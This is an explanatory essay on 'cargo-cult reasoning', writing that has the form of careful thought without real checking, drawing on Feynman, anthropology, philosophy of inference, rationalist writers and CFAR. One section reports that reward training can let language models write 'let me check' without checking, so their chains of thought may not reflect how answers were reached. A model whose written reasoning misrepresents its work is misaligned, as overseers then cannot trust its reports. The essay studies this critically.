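# Cargo-cult reasoning: the form of careful thought without the substance, in people and in machines

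## What cargo-cult reasoning is and where the term comes from

Cargo-cult reasoning is speech or writing that looks like careful thought but lacks the checking it implies. For example, a student fills in the "limitations" section of a lab report without having looked for any, or a consultant cites a study after reading only its title. A language model writes "let me check that" and then repeats its earlier answer without checking it. The name goes back to a 1974 speech in which the physicist Richard Feynman used the term "cargo cult science", after a story about Pacific islanders who built imitation airstrips. Some people think the form is worthless without the checking. Others think that everyone learns to reason by copying the form, or that only the quality of the results matters.

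### Two write-ups of one claim

Suppose a town lowers its speed limit, and a year later the council announces in a press release that road injuries have fallen by 30 percent. Two local reporters, Ruth and Martin, each write a page about it, and the two pages are identical word for word. Under the headings "claim", "evidence", "caveats" and "conclusion", they write that injuries "appear to have" fallen by 30 percent, warn that a single year's figures can mislead, and cite the council's casualty table and a review of research on speed limits.

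Ruth opened the casualty table, which listed 80 injuries for the year before the change and 56 for the year after, and calculated that the drop of 24 was 30 percent. She then read enough of the review to confirm that it covered limits of this kind and reported fewer injuries. Martin took the percentage and both references from the press release, and he added the caveat because pages like this usually have one.

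The headings, the hedge, the percentage and the citations are outward signs, meaning features that anyone can see on the page. So are counterarguments and announced checks, such as a sentence saying that the reporter compared the figure with the council's table. Inferential checking, which Ruth did, means examining a step in a way that would have given a different verdict if the step had been bad. Because the table agreed with the press release, her check didn't change what she wrote, and a reader holding both pages can't tell which is hers.

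Ruth's and Martin ways of working look alike until there is an error to find. If the table listed 65 injuries for the second year and the press office had made a mistake, Ruth's division would give 15 out of 80, about 19 percent, and she would change her page. Martin would still report 30 percent, with the same hedge and the same citation, even though the table he cites would contradict him.

Some made-up but reasonable rates illustrate how seldom a reader would see the difference. Suppose one claim in ten of this sort contains an error, and Ruth's habits would expose four out of five errors without leading her to reject any sound claims. Martin passes every claim, so he is right 90 percent of the time. Out of 100 claims, Ruth would reject 8 and pass 92, of which 90 are sound, so about 98 percent of the claims she passes are right. Her pages are better overall, but 92 of the 100 pairs of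 pages would be identical.

Any check catches only certain kinds of error. Ruth's arithmetic would have exposed a miscalculated percentage, but it would not have shown that a hospital had stopped recording minor injuries halfway through the year. Martin may have sincerely believed that he had checked his paragraph because he reread it and found it plausible, but he could have done that whatever number was in the table. Cargo-cult reasoning can still lead to a true conclusion, as Martin's did in the first version of the story.

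### Feynman's speech at Caltech

Feynman's *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a commencement address at the California Institute of Technology, was largely about fields that looked scientific but produced few results. Feynman had looked into reflexology and into Uri Geller, who claimed to bend keys by rubbing them but failed to bend any. He then turned to things that more people believe in, such as expert methods for teaching children to read and for dealing with criminals. He noted that despite many theories and studies, reading scores hardly rose and crime did not fall.

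The story Feynman told to make the point is now much better known than the rest of the speech. In it, people in the South Seas had seen aeroplanes land with goods during the war, and they wanted the aeroplanes back. So they laid out runways, lit fires along the sides, and sat a man in a wooden hut with two pieces of wood on his head for headphones and bars of bamboo for antennas. "The form is perfect," Feynman said, but no aeroplanes landed.

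Feynman then admitted that he could not easily say what was missing. He said that explaining it to the islanders would be just as hard, and would not be a matter of telling them how to improve the shapes of the earphones. This matters because if the missing thing were one more visible feature, somebody could add it and the imitation would be complete.

Feynman called for scientific integrity, a form of honesty he described as "a kind of leaning over backwards". An experimenter should report everything that might make the result invalid, including other causes that could explain it and the experiments that ruled those causes out. Anyone who advertises a theory should also report the facts that disagree with it, and the theory should get something right beyond the facts that suggested it. Feynman contrasted this with an advertisement claiming that Wesson cooking oil does not soak through food.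 The claim was true but misleading, because no oil soaks through food at one temperature and all oils do at another, including Wesson.

Another of Feynman's examples is more directly about checking results. A psychology student at Cornell wanted to see whether rats would still behave as they had in an earlier experiment if she changed the conditions. Feynman told her to repeat the earlier experiment in her own laboratory first, since otherwise she could not know that a difference came from the new conditions. Her professor refused because somebody had already done that experiment.

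The other example, from physics, illustrates Feynman's general rule that "you must not fool yourself—and you are the easiest person to fool". Robert Millikan's oil-drop measurement of the electron's charge came out a little too low, and later measurements crept upwards from it instead of jumping to the right value. Feynman's explanation was that physicists who got a number well above Millikan's looked for a mistake, while those who got a number near his did not look so hard. These were competent people doing real checks, but because they checked results near Millikan's less thoroughly, a mistake that brought a result closer to his had a good chance of surviving.

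Integrity only partly defines what the imitation lacks. A list of possible flaws is useful if its author looked for flaws, but anyone can write one without looking, as Martin did with his caveat. Once researchers know that readers expect candour, they can imitate that too by writing a paragraph that sounds candid. Feynman presented integrity as one feature that is generally missing, not as the whole answer, and his criterion is best read as a description of how people behave when they really are checking.

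### From science to thinking in general

The idea of cargo-cult science extends easily to ordinary reasoning, partly because educators have long modeled good thinking on science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking* traces the use of "critical thinking" as the name of an educational goal to the American philosopher John Dewey, who in 1910 more often called it "reflective thinking." Dewey defined it as "active, persistent and careful consideration" of a belief or supposed piece of knowledge, looking at both what supports it and what would follow from it. He identified the habit of such consideration with a scientific attitude of mind. Because Dewey was defining an activity, a writer can set out the grounds for a belief without having done the thinking he described.

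In one of Dewey's examples, a student washing up took tumblers out of hot suds and stood them mouth downward on a plate, and bubbles appeared outside the rims. The student guessed that cold air had got in on the way to the plate and was expanding as the glass warmed it. To test this, the student shook some tumblers to trap cold air in them and lifted others out mouth downward to keep it out. Bubbles appeared on every shaken tumbler and on none of the others. If they had appeared on both, the student would have had to give up the idea. A written account that merely mentioned cold air as a likely cause could sound just as thoughtful, even if nobody had tested it.

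Dewey had also noticed the imitation, more than sixty years before Feynman's speech. In the same book, he complained about schools that taught pupils to "analyze" their work into fixed steps in a fixed order, as though reciting the steps were the same as understanding the subject. His complaint is a good description of cargo-cult reasoning in a classroom.

Later definitions of critical thinking vary. One cited in the encyclopedia has three parts: the thinker is trying to decide what to believe or do, is trying to meet standards of accuracy that suit the task, and meets them to some degree. Martin fails the first part because he wasn't trying to decide anything. Inferential checking is narrower than critical thinking and often more routine. The encyclopedia excludes the routine use of an algorithm from critical thinking. Dividing 24 by 80 is very routine, but it would have exposed the press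 office's mistake.

### The case against the metaphor

The airstrip story is a badly misleading account of Melanesia, the group of southwest Pacific islands that includes New Guinea, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu. In *Cargo cults*, the anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom (2018) traces the phrase to November 1945, when a white resident named Norris Mervyn Bird used it in a colonial news magazine. Bird feared that half-understood Christian teaching about equality would unsettle the local people. So the phrase began as an insult, but anthropologists soon adopted it and applied it to movements, 185 by one anthropologist's count, that were often quite different from one another.

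Some of these movements were much older than the wartime airfields. Around Vailala in Papua, from about 1919, people predicted that their ancestors would return on steamships loaded with goods. Believers gave up their initiation ceremonies, took up marching and drilling, and sat at flower-covered tables to imitate Australian tea parties. In the 1930s a New Guinea prophet called Mambu taught that ancestors inside a volcano were making goods for their descendants. The colonial authorities jailed him for six months.

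Shirriff (2025), in *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, went through many such reports and found that believers expected ships much more often than aeroplanes. Christianity appears throughout the reports. In one version of Genesis, God gives Adam and Eve tinned meat, rice and tobacco, then takes it all away when they offend him. Shirriff also describes the setting that Feynman left out, in which Europeans took the best land, kidnapped labourers, flogged workers, and levied a head tax to push people into plantation jobs. The goods themselves were often secondary. According to Lindstrom, anthropologists have interpreted "cargo" as moral salvation, respect or political independence. The founder of one movement, Paliau Maloat, later won a seat in Papua New Guinea's parliament.

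It is uncertain where Feynman got his version. Shirriff suspects *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 film that ends with a bamboo aeroplane on a mountaintop runway and torches burning at nightfall. A Los Angeles cinema showed it two months before the speech. The historian David Aubin (2025), in *Is Small Science Cargo Cult?*, suggests another possible source, a 1959 *Scientific American* article by the anthropologist Peter Worsley, which described islanders preparing airfields, roads and docks for magic planes and ships. Aubin also found that Feynman was not the first to apply the phrase to science. The historian Hunter Dupree used it in 1961, along with the image of bamboo antennas, to describe a public that knows science only by its products. His article came out before the film, so the film cannot be the original source of the antennas. Derek de Solla Price, another historian, borrowed the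 phrase from Dupree in 1963.

Imitation radio equipment like the kind Feynman described did exist. Shirriff cites a 1943 patrol report of a bamboo "wireless house" with a rope aerial. Feynman's error was mostly in his explanation. The villagers told the patrol that the radio was for news of the return of Jesus, who would give them weapons to overthrow white rule. They built it out of a religious and political hope, rather than in a failed attempt to copy air traffic control.

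Shirriff traced the photographs that illustrate online articles about cargo cults. They included an aeroplane from a Japanese straw festival, a British farmer's straw copy of a radio telescope, and an abandoned wind-tunnel model of a Soviet spacecraft. People warning against empty imitation had used these pictures without finding out what they showed.

Shirriff also complains that the phrase has come to mean too many things. "Cargo-cult programming" means including code that serves no real purpose, but a program written that way may still run well, whereas Feynman's aeroplanes never land. Lindstrom's *Even More Strange Stories of Desire* (2013) collects uses of the label against presidential candidates, business plans and baseball's fondness for pitchers who finish the game, and finds that it now fits almost anything a critic dislikes. Chapman, who favours the metaphor, uses it just as broadly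 in Meaningness' *Upgrade your cargo cult for the win*, applying it to most of what people with PhDs call science.

The statisticians Megan Higgs and Andrew Gelman made a different objection in 2025. They agree that a lot of research imitates the form of science without the substance, but they worry that the label shifts criticism from a field's methods to the people who follow them, many of whom are doing what their field taught them to do. They also think the label makes the problem look easy to fix. In their view, telling researchers to swap one statistical test for another is like telling the islanders to reshape the headphones, when the real work is in measurement, study design and connecting statistical models with scientific ones. In a later post, *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc*, Gelman added that the islanders lived far from the institutions they copied, while some of the worst studies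 come from professors at leading universities. He considered "ritualistic science", "mimicry science" and a comparison with professional wrestling as alternatives, but wasn't happy with any of them.

But Gelman was looking for a new name for something he still thought was real. The historical objection is strong enough to rule out the airstrip story as history, but the difference between Ruth and Martin would be the same if nobody in the Pacific had ever built a runway. Vagueness is a reason to define the term rather than replace it, since a new label would probably be used just as loosely. The objection about blaming people is a good reason to apply "cargo-cult" only to a piece of reasoning, or a single step in it, and not to a person. Martin may reason carefully about other things, such as his tax return. Used this way, the term doesn't imply anything about a person's motives or whether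 the conclusion is true.

Aubin gives another reason to be cautious about judging motives. Small research groups copy big science's grant-writing style, team-building and fashionable vocabulary. Aubin argues that they do this knowingly, because their survival depends on speaking the dominant language. When funders reward the signs of good work, people will produce those signs even without doing the work.

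### Language models and their written reasoning

Rewards also shape language models, quite literally. Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. The model answers a question by generating one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on those before it. Because the training text includes proofs, worked solutions and tutors' explanations, the model can write prose with all the outward signs of reasoning.

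Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that in 2022 researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the request included examples of written-out reasoning, or even just the instruction to "think step by step". The text that a model then writes before its answer is its chain of thought. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) likens it to something a tutor might say. The model takes in its own earlier words as it writes, so they can affect the answer, though not necessarily in the way a reader would suppose. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

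A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought without being asked. The first was OpenAI's o1, in 2024. According to Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), developers start with basic training on text, then teach the model to follow instructions and give the kind of answer people prefer. They then train it on reasoning problems, using more examples and reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever was rewarded. The reward usually depends on the final answer, which is easy to grade in mathematics and programming by checking whether the solution is correct or the program runs. This training works well enough that reasoning models have reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one of OpenAI's solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, on the first attempt.

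A reward of this kind places few constraints on the text in the middle. If a model recomputes a figure in one chain of thought and writes "let me check" without checking anything in another, both earn the same reward as long as they end in the right number, much as Ruth and Martin would get the same praise from an editor who saw only their pages. Outsiders often cannot inspect the original text. OpenAI has not published the raw chains of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy. For the unit distance problem, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had prepared with the help of another model.

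Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which includes Stechly and Valmeekam, has already used Feynman's phrase "cargo cult" in this field. The group applied it to people who mistake a chain of thought for human thinking because it looks like human thinking, not to the models themselves. The Decoder's *Wait a minute! Researchers say AI's "chains of thought" are not signs* reports on the group's position paper.

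## The view that the form of reasoning is empty without checking

People who hold this view think that steps, caveats and citations are only as good as the checking behind them. They disagree about what imitation reasoning lacks. Feynman said it lacks integrity, which describes how an honest investigator behaves. Later writers have tried to say what is missing from the thinking itself, and one of the clearest attempts uses a classroom puzzle about heat.

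### Passwords and the metal plate

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, a teacher asks the class why the far side of a metal plate beside a radiator feels warmer than the near side. Answering "I don't know" earns no credit. But all semester the teacher has been explaining things by conduction, convection or radiation, so a student tries "Eh, maybe because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, calls this guessing a password. The student picks the phrase because it might earn a mark, without predicting anything in particular about the plate.

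Anyone who did use the idea of conduction would be puzzled, because it predicts the opposite. Heat flows from hotter places to cooler ones, and in a flat plate the temperature T obeys the diffusion equation:

∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

Here t is time, x is the distance from the radiator side, and α is a constant that depends on the metal. Once the temperatures have settled, the left side of the equation is zero, so the temperature must change in a straight line from one face to the other. If the near face is at 50 degrees and the far face at 40, a thermometer halfway through should read 45. With the radiator as the only source of heat, the far face can't settle at a higher temperature than the near one. If it is warmer, perhaps another source is heating it, or somebody turned the plate round a minute ago.

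Yudkowsky imagines a student who gets this far and notices the confusion. The student wonders whether the near side only feels cooler because its material passes less heat to the hand, and measures its temperature to check. When that idea fails, the student thinks of holding a match to the plate to see whether heat spreads through it normally. Even a vague picture of something flowing is enough if it leads the student to try the match, but reciting the equation isn't, since a student can memorise the symbols without expecting any particular result.

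The student who guessed would have said "heat conduction" just as readily if the near side had been warmer. An explanation that fits either result can't have come from examining the plate, and it has the same fault as Martin's paragraph.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that words are not true or false in themselves. At nine, he was proud of knowing that light was waves. Years later he spent three days, on and off, thinking about the wave equation, and realised that he had never known what physicists meant by "wave". But a nine-year-old who repeats a physicist's sentence can still pass on a truth, just as someone can pass on a phone message without understanding it. The child can't tell if the sentence has been garbled, though, and that weakness is serious enough to support Yudkowsky's case without the stronger claim.

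He also asks whether he is being too harsh, since "heat conduction?" might be a first step towards the answer. He accepts this, provided the student goes on to ask what heat conduction predicts. But he worries that outside school there may be no teacher to mark the guess wrong, and the student will stop at the guess.

### Fake thinking and real thinking

Yudkowsky's test depends on what a thinker expects to observe. In *Fake thinking and real thinking* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to describe how the difference feels from the inside, using five contrasts.

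| Contrast | Towards the fake end | Towards the real end |
|---|---|---|
| Map and world | Attention stays on the concepts | Attention goes past the concepts to the things they stand for |
| Hollow and solid | The thinker secretly suspects the concepts are empty | The thinker expects them to point at something, even if imperfectly |
| Rote and new | The thinker repeats a stored thought | The thinker works something out |
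| Soldier and scout | The thinker defends a position chosen in advance | The thinker just wants to get it right |
| Dry and visceral | The subject feels abstract | The subject has a grip at gut level |

Carlsmith's main example is his own thinking about the risks of AI. At the fake end, he shuffles terms like "AGI" and "doom" and rehearses what he has heard elsewhere. At the real end, he senses that there will be a particular future, with particular machines in it, and that he is trying to see what it is like. He says the five contrasts are distinct but tend to go together.

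Carlsmith's extreme case is the competitive debating he did for a few months in high school. The debaters drew diagrams of the exchange, read out quotations from experts, and talked as fast as they could. An argument scored if the other side failed to answer it. The content hardly mattered, and Carlsmith imagines the perfected version as two fast-talking robots trading "Attack 1" and "Block 1". Everyone checked whether each argument had a reply, but this was the wrong sort of checking for finding the truth, because an expert's false figure still scored if nobody challenged it.

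Carlsmith has doubts about the word "fake", which he finds too mean and too suggestive of pretence. He also thinks that thinking towards the fake end of the spectrum is sometimes appropriate. Using a map is quicker than re-examining it, and a stored answer may be correct. Somebody deciding whether to take a jacket to a meeting doesn't need to feel the cold viscerally or think afresh about jackets. He suggests that real thinking is worth the effort roughly in proportion to the stakes and the difficulty of the subject.

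The evidence that the five contrasts go together is mostly Carlsmith's observation of himself, and the contrasts only partly match the difference between checking and not checking. Ruth's division was rote and dry, but it was a real check, and someone else can have a gut feeling for a subject without testing any of their beliefs about it. The contrast between soldier and scout matches best, because a scout is ready to change position if the evidence supports it.

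In *Fictional Thinking and Real Thinking*, John Wentworth (writing as johnswentworth, 2025) thinks the single underlying distinction is which world a thought is about. A spreadsheet of crop yields is about the physical world, and a Harry Potter novel is about a fictional one. Someone who explains how to fix a printer, and then admits that this is only how it *should* work, has been describing what he calls "should world". For Wentworth, real thinking about the printer means checking that each part does what it should. He borrows Carlsmith's opening image, from C. S. Lewis, of children playing at burglars who suddenly hear what may be a real footstep. Their thoughts, which had been about pretend burglars, are then about real ones, even if the house turns out to be empty.

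Two readers who commented on the essay described cases that don't fit. Peter Barnett knew at twenty that factory farming was horrific, and used to say that future generations would count it among the worst moral crimes in history, but he kept eating the meat. He never doubted that the farms were real. Wentworth replied that minds have parts, and that Barnett's gut had treated the farms as fiction whatever he said aloud. That may be so, but if failing to act is enough to show that a thought was fictional, it is hard to see what could count against the theory. Barnett's opinion may also have been well checked. It didn't affect his behaviour, but that is a different failing from cargo-cult reasoning.

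The other reader, Mateusz Bagiński, pointed to pure mathematics. The monster group, an enormous algebraic structure, probably isn't embodied in the physical world, yet a mathematician can think about it as seriously as Andrew Wiles thought about Fermat's Last Theorem. Bagiński also mentioned the moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who said he would have wasted much of his life if there were no objective moral truths.

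The mathematical example is a strong one. Wentworth says that physical reality is special because it can "push back against us", but a proof can also fail, however much its author wants it to work. It seems to matter most whether anything could show the thinker to be wrong, as a thermometer can for the metal plate and a counterexample can for a theorem. This criterion also fills a gap in Yudkowsky's test, which relies on expected experiences and so is less useful where there is nothing to measure.

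### What makes a series of thoughts an inference

Philosophers have approached the same problem through the basing relation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002) defines as the relation that holds when a reason is the reason for which someone holds a belief. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives the example of two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and believe they will get an A. Anna believes it because of her results, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. They have equally good evidence, but only Anna's belief is based on it.

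There are several theories of this link. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) describes one on which Anna's belief rests on her results if she is disposed to revise it or give it up when she loses them as a reason. If the department announced that it had mixed up the exam scripts, Anna would think again and Barry would go on hoping. On this theory, Martin's belief rested on the press release, since he would have given up the belief if the council had withdrawn the release. His page goes wrong by citing a different reason, the casualty table, which he never opened.

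A belief doesn't always rest on what caused it. *What is inference?* (Boghossian, 2012) illustrates this with a case from Alvin Plantinga, in which a man sees Aline, drops his coffee in surprise, and comes to believe that his shirt is stained. Seeing her caused the belief, but he didn't infer the stain from her presence. Inference can be missing even when the causal link is more direct. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and is always led straight to "Yet there is so much suffering in the world", but isn't reasoning from the first thought to the second.

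Boghossian proposes the Taking Condition, which he develops from a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege. To infer something, a thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The depressive doesn't take his own fun as evidence of anyone's suffering. The condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see this without going through a proof.

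It is difficult to say what "taking" is. Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* shows why, and it can be retold with Boghossian's example. Achilles points out that it rained last night, and that if it rained last night, the streets are wet. The Tortoise accepts both statements but won't accept that the streets are wet. So Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, the streets are wet. The Tortoise accepts that too, and asks why these three premises should make anyone accept the conclusion. Achilles adds a fourth, and the exchange can continue forever.

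The best argument for the checking view is that a thinker has to draw the conclusion at some point, and writing another sentence can't replace that step. A writer can put down every premise and add "it clearly follows that" without having inferred anything.

The regress also threatens Boghossian's account. If taking is another belief, the thinker would have to infer the conclusion from that belief too. In 2012 he considered explaining taking in terms of beliefs, intuitions and rules, found problems with each, and leaned towards treating rule-following as impossible to analyse further.

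Boghossian was more hopeful in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018). He now thought that in simple cases the thinker has a vivid impression that if the premises are true the conclusion must be, and doesn't need to infer this from anything. The impression can guide thought without a further inference, just as a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand to any ball on the left can act on that intention without working anything out. The tennis player is good evidence that this kind of guidance exists, but the example doesn't explain how it works. McHugh and Way had already objected in *Against the Taking Condition* (2016) that an intuition seems to need either an extra premise or extra reasoning before it can lead anyone to a conclusion.

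### Children and habitual judgment

McHugh and Way's other main complaint is that the condition asks too much. Boghossian himself had raised the case of Luke, a small child playing hide-and-seek who sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. Luke thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but a child that young may not have the idea of one statement supporting another.

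Boghossian later answered that the idea needed is very basic. He guesses that children acquire it when they learn to tell appearance from reality, at around three or four, though he says he doesn't know the research. He adds that children understand the word "so" early, and that adults tell them not to jump to conclusions, which would be pointless if children couldn't help it.

Quick adult judgments raise a similar problem. The philosopher Mark Richard gives the example of someone who finds that a light won't go on and at once thinks, "I probably pulled the wire out of the fixture changing the bulb." The thinker doesn't notice any steps. Boghossian replies that the taking is tacit, and he compares it to using a phone. New owners follow explicit rules for unlocking it, and after a while they do it without paying attention. They still have the rules, because they try to recall them when the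 phone doesn't respond.

That is convincing for skills that began as instructions, but less so for an experienced nurse who can tell that a patient is getting worse and has never been able to explain how. Boghossian allows that people can see that premises support a conclusion without knowing why, but the nurse may also be unable to name the premises.

Some philosophers therefore want something weaker. McHugh and Way discuss how odd it is to conclude from a horoscope that you'll pass a test while also judging that horoscopes are no guide to test results. They point out that a modest rule would account for this oddity by requiring only that a reasoner not think the premises *fail* to support the conclusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Inferential Transitions* that rules built into the structure of the mind are enough for an implicit kind of taking. Smithies argues in *Inference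 Without the Taking Condition* that the condition can't account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

The condition is probably too strong as a requirement on every inference. It also isn't a test for checking. Martin met it without checking anything, because he took the press release to support his claim and wrote the claim down for that reason. The piping plover, a bird, seems to check without meeting the condition. In an example from the philosopher Hilary Kornblith, a nesting plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away, but stops pretending for a particular animal that has proved harmless. A frog, by contrast, goes on swallowing pellets that look like flies. The plover's behaviour changes when the evidence does, whether or not the bird has any idea that one thing can support another. Boghossian would not call this inference, because he reserves the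 word for thinkers who could have done otherwise and whom we can hold responsible.

He excludes machines on similar grounds, since we blame the designers or users when a machine reasons badly. But wherever the blame falls, a machine's step might still have come out differently if the premises had been bad, which is what inferential checking requires.

### Language models and learning from form alone

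Critics of language models have another argument, which doesn't depend on blame. A basic language model learns only from text. A child learns what "smoke" means partly by seeing and smelling smoke, whereas the model learns only which words tend to appear near "smoke". The argument goes that no amount of reading can connect those words to the things they refer to, so the model's sentences have the form of language without the meaning. In Yudkowsky's terms, the model would be a student who has millions of passwords but no plate to touch. In 2021 Emily Bender and three co-authors gave the idea its best-known label, "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

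Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, apply the argument to abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn may suppose that it has rained. In the fuller version, called inference to the best explanation, the person also considers the sprinkler and decides which explanation fits better. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models only appear to reason this way, because they are trained on explanations people have written and produce text with the same form.

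One of Floridi and colleagues' examples is an invented question about why a car might not start on a cold morning. The imagined model's answer mentions a weak battery and thickened oil, and ends, "Based on your description, the battery is the most likely explanation". This last sentence implies that the model weighed evidence, but the user described nothing beyond the cold. Floridi and colleagues say the model has picked up the sentence as a typical way to finish. They think models can propose explanations but can't test them, and that they tend to offer one even when they should ask for more information.

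Readers are easily taken in by such text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this to seeing faces in clouds and call it "linguistic pareidolia". They note that Descartes considered the ability to use words aptly in endlessly varied situations the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine came close to it until recently. They also warn that the illusion doesn't make every claim about a machine's abilities false, so each claim needs its own evidence.

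Floridi and colleagues write that nothing extraordinary distinguishes one GPT model from the next except scale and broader training data. That was already out of date, because OpenAI had been training reasoning models with rewards for correct answers since 2024. Those rewards are a kind of feedback from outside the text, though a model can earn them without checking anything.

Their explanation of models' successes has held up less well. When a model outperforms people, they suggest that it may have seen many similar examples, and they expect it to struggle with truly new problems. Much of their evidence comes from older systems, including GPT-3, which had trouble with altered analogy puzzles, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which readily accepted fallacies. AI-written proofs of open problems, such as the 2026 solution to the unit distance problem, can't have been recalled, because nobody had solved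 those problems before. A model might still find a new proof by combining familiar methods, but human mathematicians do that too.

Floridi and colleagues also rely heavily on the fact that a model produces its text by sampling likely words, which is weaker evidence than it seems. They observe that whether a process counts as random can depend on the level of description. In their example, a man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads looks unpredictable only to people who don't know about the coin. Similarly, a description of Ruth's brain cells firing wouldn't show whether she had checked the table, and a description of word-by-word sampling doesn't show whether a step in the text would have changed if the premises had.

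The premise about contact with the world has held up best, at least for the text-only models that the paper covers. Mathematical results do little to weaken it, because everything needed to check a proof can be written on the page, while checking a car's battery requires examining the car. A model with a search engine or a sensor could look things up or measure them. Floridi and colleagues answer that having to add such tools only proves their point, but people need outside sources too, as Ruth needed to open the table to check the council's figure.

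## The view that imitation is how reasoning is learned

People who hold the learning view think most reasoners begin by copying the form of careful thought. A trainee reporter, for example, might write a page like Martin's in the first week and start opening the tables only after an editor asks where a figure came from. Those who hold this view can agree that the trainee's first page is empty and still see it as a normal early stage of learning, but they have to explain how anyone gets past that stage.

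### Going through the motions

David Chapman, who did AI research as a graduate student at MIT, argues for this view in the Meaningness essay in which he calls most science cargo-cult science. He says new graduate students know facts and some methods of calculation. In their laboratory courses they used equipment to get answers their teachers already knew, which is nothing like finding out something new. So they begin research by copying the people around them, often without seeing the point. Those who are "smart and lucky" gradually understand what they are doing and start to invent their own methods. Chapman concludes that "you can only begin your career as a scientist by doing cargo-cult science", and he thinks almost all scientists get stuck there.

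Chapman then asks why an imitation airport brings no planes. His history of the islanders is no better than Feynman's, but his argument works just as well for an imaginary airport. He doesn't think the main thing missing is equipment. He has landed at an Alaskan airport that was a dry river bed with the larger rocks cleared away and a closet-sized shed, and a modern airport would be useless with nobody competent to run it. He doesn't think the main thing missing is understanding either. Hardly anyone who rides a bicycle can explain how it works, and he suspects that expert ground crews don't understand much of what they do.

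In Chapman's view, learners mainly lack feedback and a real job among people who already have the skill. Nobody learns to drive safely by watching drivers, so a learner needs someone in the next seat to correct mistakes. Chapman takes his general account from Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's book *Situated Learning*, which calls the arrangement "legitimate peripheral participation". The learner participates by working with competent people. The role is legitimate because the group has accepted the learner, and peripheral because it begins with small, low-risk but useful tasks. The experts have a reason to correct mistakes because they rely on this work. If a new laboratory member mislabels samples, for example, the supervisor's results suffer.

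Chapman stretches the word "legitimate" when he imagines islanders who learn from manuals and videos to do a ground crew's work perfectly. He says airlines still wouldn't land there because nobody has certified the islanders. But these islanders have the skill and lack only permission to use it. Reasoning doesn't require permission in the same way, since an outsider's correct proof is still correct. A legitimate role helps someone learn to reason mostly because it is a good way to get corrected.

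Chapman himself raises a more serious difficulty. Communities pass on bad habits along with good ones, and he thinks shared practices have led nutrition science badly wrong, even though its members are not stupid or malicious. An apprentice in such a field could have a real job and get plenty of correction, yet become skilled in bad methods. Chapman therefore adds a second stage, in which people who have mastered their community's methods learn to see the limits of those methods. He offers no procedure for reaching this stage, which he thinks depends on attitudes. He suggests that curiosity, courage and the desire to understand may matter even more than the honesty Feynman asked for.

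### Feedback that rewarded the wrong thing

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) ran workshops that taught techniques for thinking better. Its history is a useful test of Chapman's account because the instructors had a close community and a lot of feedback. Even so, Anna Salamon writes in *my low-quality thoughts on why CFAR didn't get farther* that the organisation made less progress than she had hoped towards an art of rationality that helps with hard problems.

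Salamon, who helped develop the curriculum, says the staff judged a class by how useful it felt to the instructors, how much the students liked it, and whether it seemed to change them for the better. The staff sometimes followed up months or years later, but they seldom judged a class by whether it had helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop. She calls the result "guessing the student's password", which reverses the roles in Yudkowsky's classroom example.

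Salamon gives several reasons why this was hard to avoid. Trying a technique on real work is slow and unpredictable, and it rarely impresses anyone. In groups that do admire such trials, people are tempted to pretend they have done them. Many students also came with goals, such as career success, where persuading people can bring visible progress faster than understanding does. She had hoped that concern about the dangers of AI would keep the teaching honest, but it took too long to find out whether a technique had helped with those dangers.

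One technique, "internal double crux", shows how the drift happened. A person holds a conversation between their gut expectations and their more abstract beliefs until the two agree. Salamon based it partly on what mathematicians do when they have followed a proof but still can't see why the theorem must be true. She featured it prominently in workshops on AI risk, largely because it often persuaded people to take the risk seriously. She also used it with a man she calls Bob, who had burnt out doing AI safety work. Bob stopped worrying, went back to the work and burnt out again about a year later. The exercise seemed to give both sides a fair hearing, but one side nearly always won, so it was a weak check. Salamon now suspects that it often helped people talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe.

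Salamon labels all of this "personal guesswork", and she had no comparison group. Some participants credit the workshops with lasting benefits, and she lists real achievements too. One technique was included because it had helped with actual research. Her account is therefore weak evidence about how well CFAR taught, but it is better evidence that Chapman's recipe also needs feedback that depends on whether the reasoning worked. Other people's approval is an unreliable substitute for that feedback.

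### Useless steps and faster wheels

Psychologists use the term overimitation for copying the visibly pointless parts of a demonstration. *Social Learning in the Real-World* tested this with a transparent puzzle box that had a reward inside. A demonstrator used a stick to slide a bolt off the top of the box, then pushed the stick through the hole and struck a false ceiling several times, which did nothing. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and pulled out the reward with the stick's magnetic tip. The clear walls made it possible to see that opening the door was enough to reach the reward. Both children and adults still copied the useless steps, even when they didn't know they were in an experiment.

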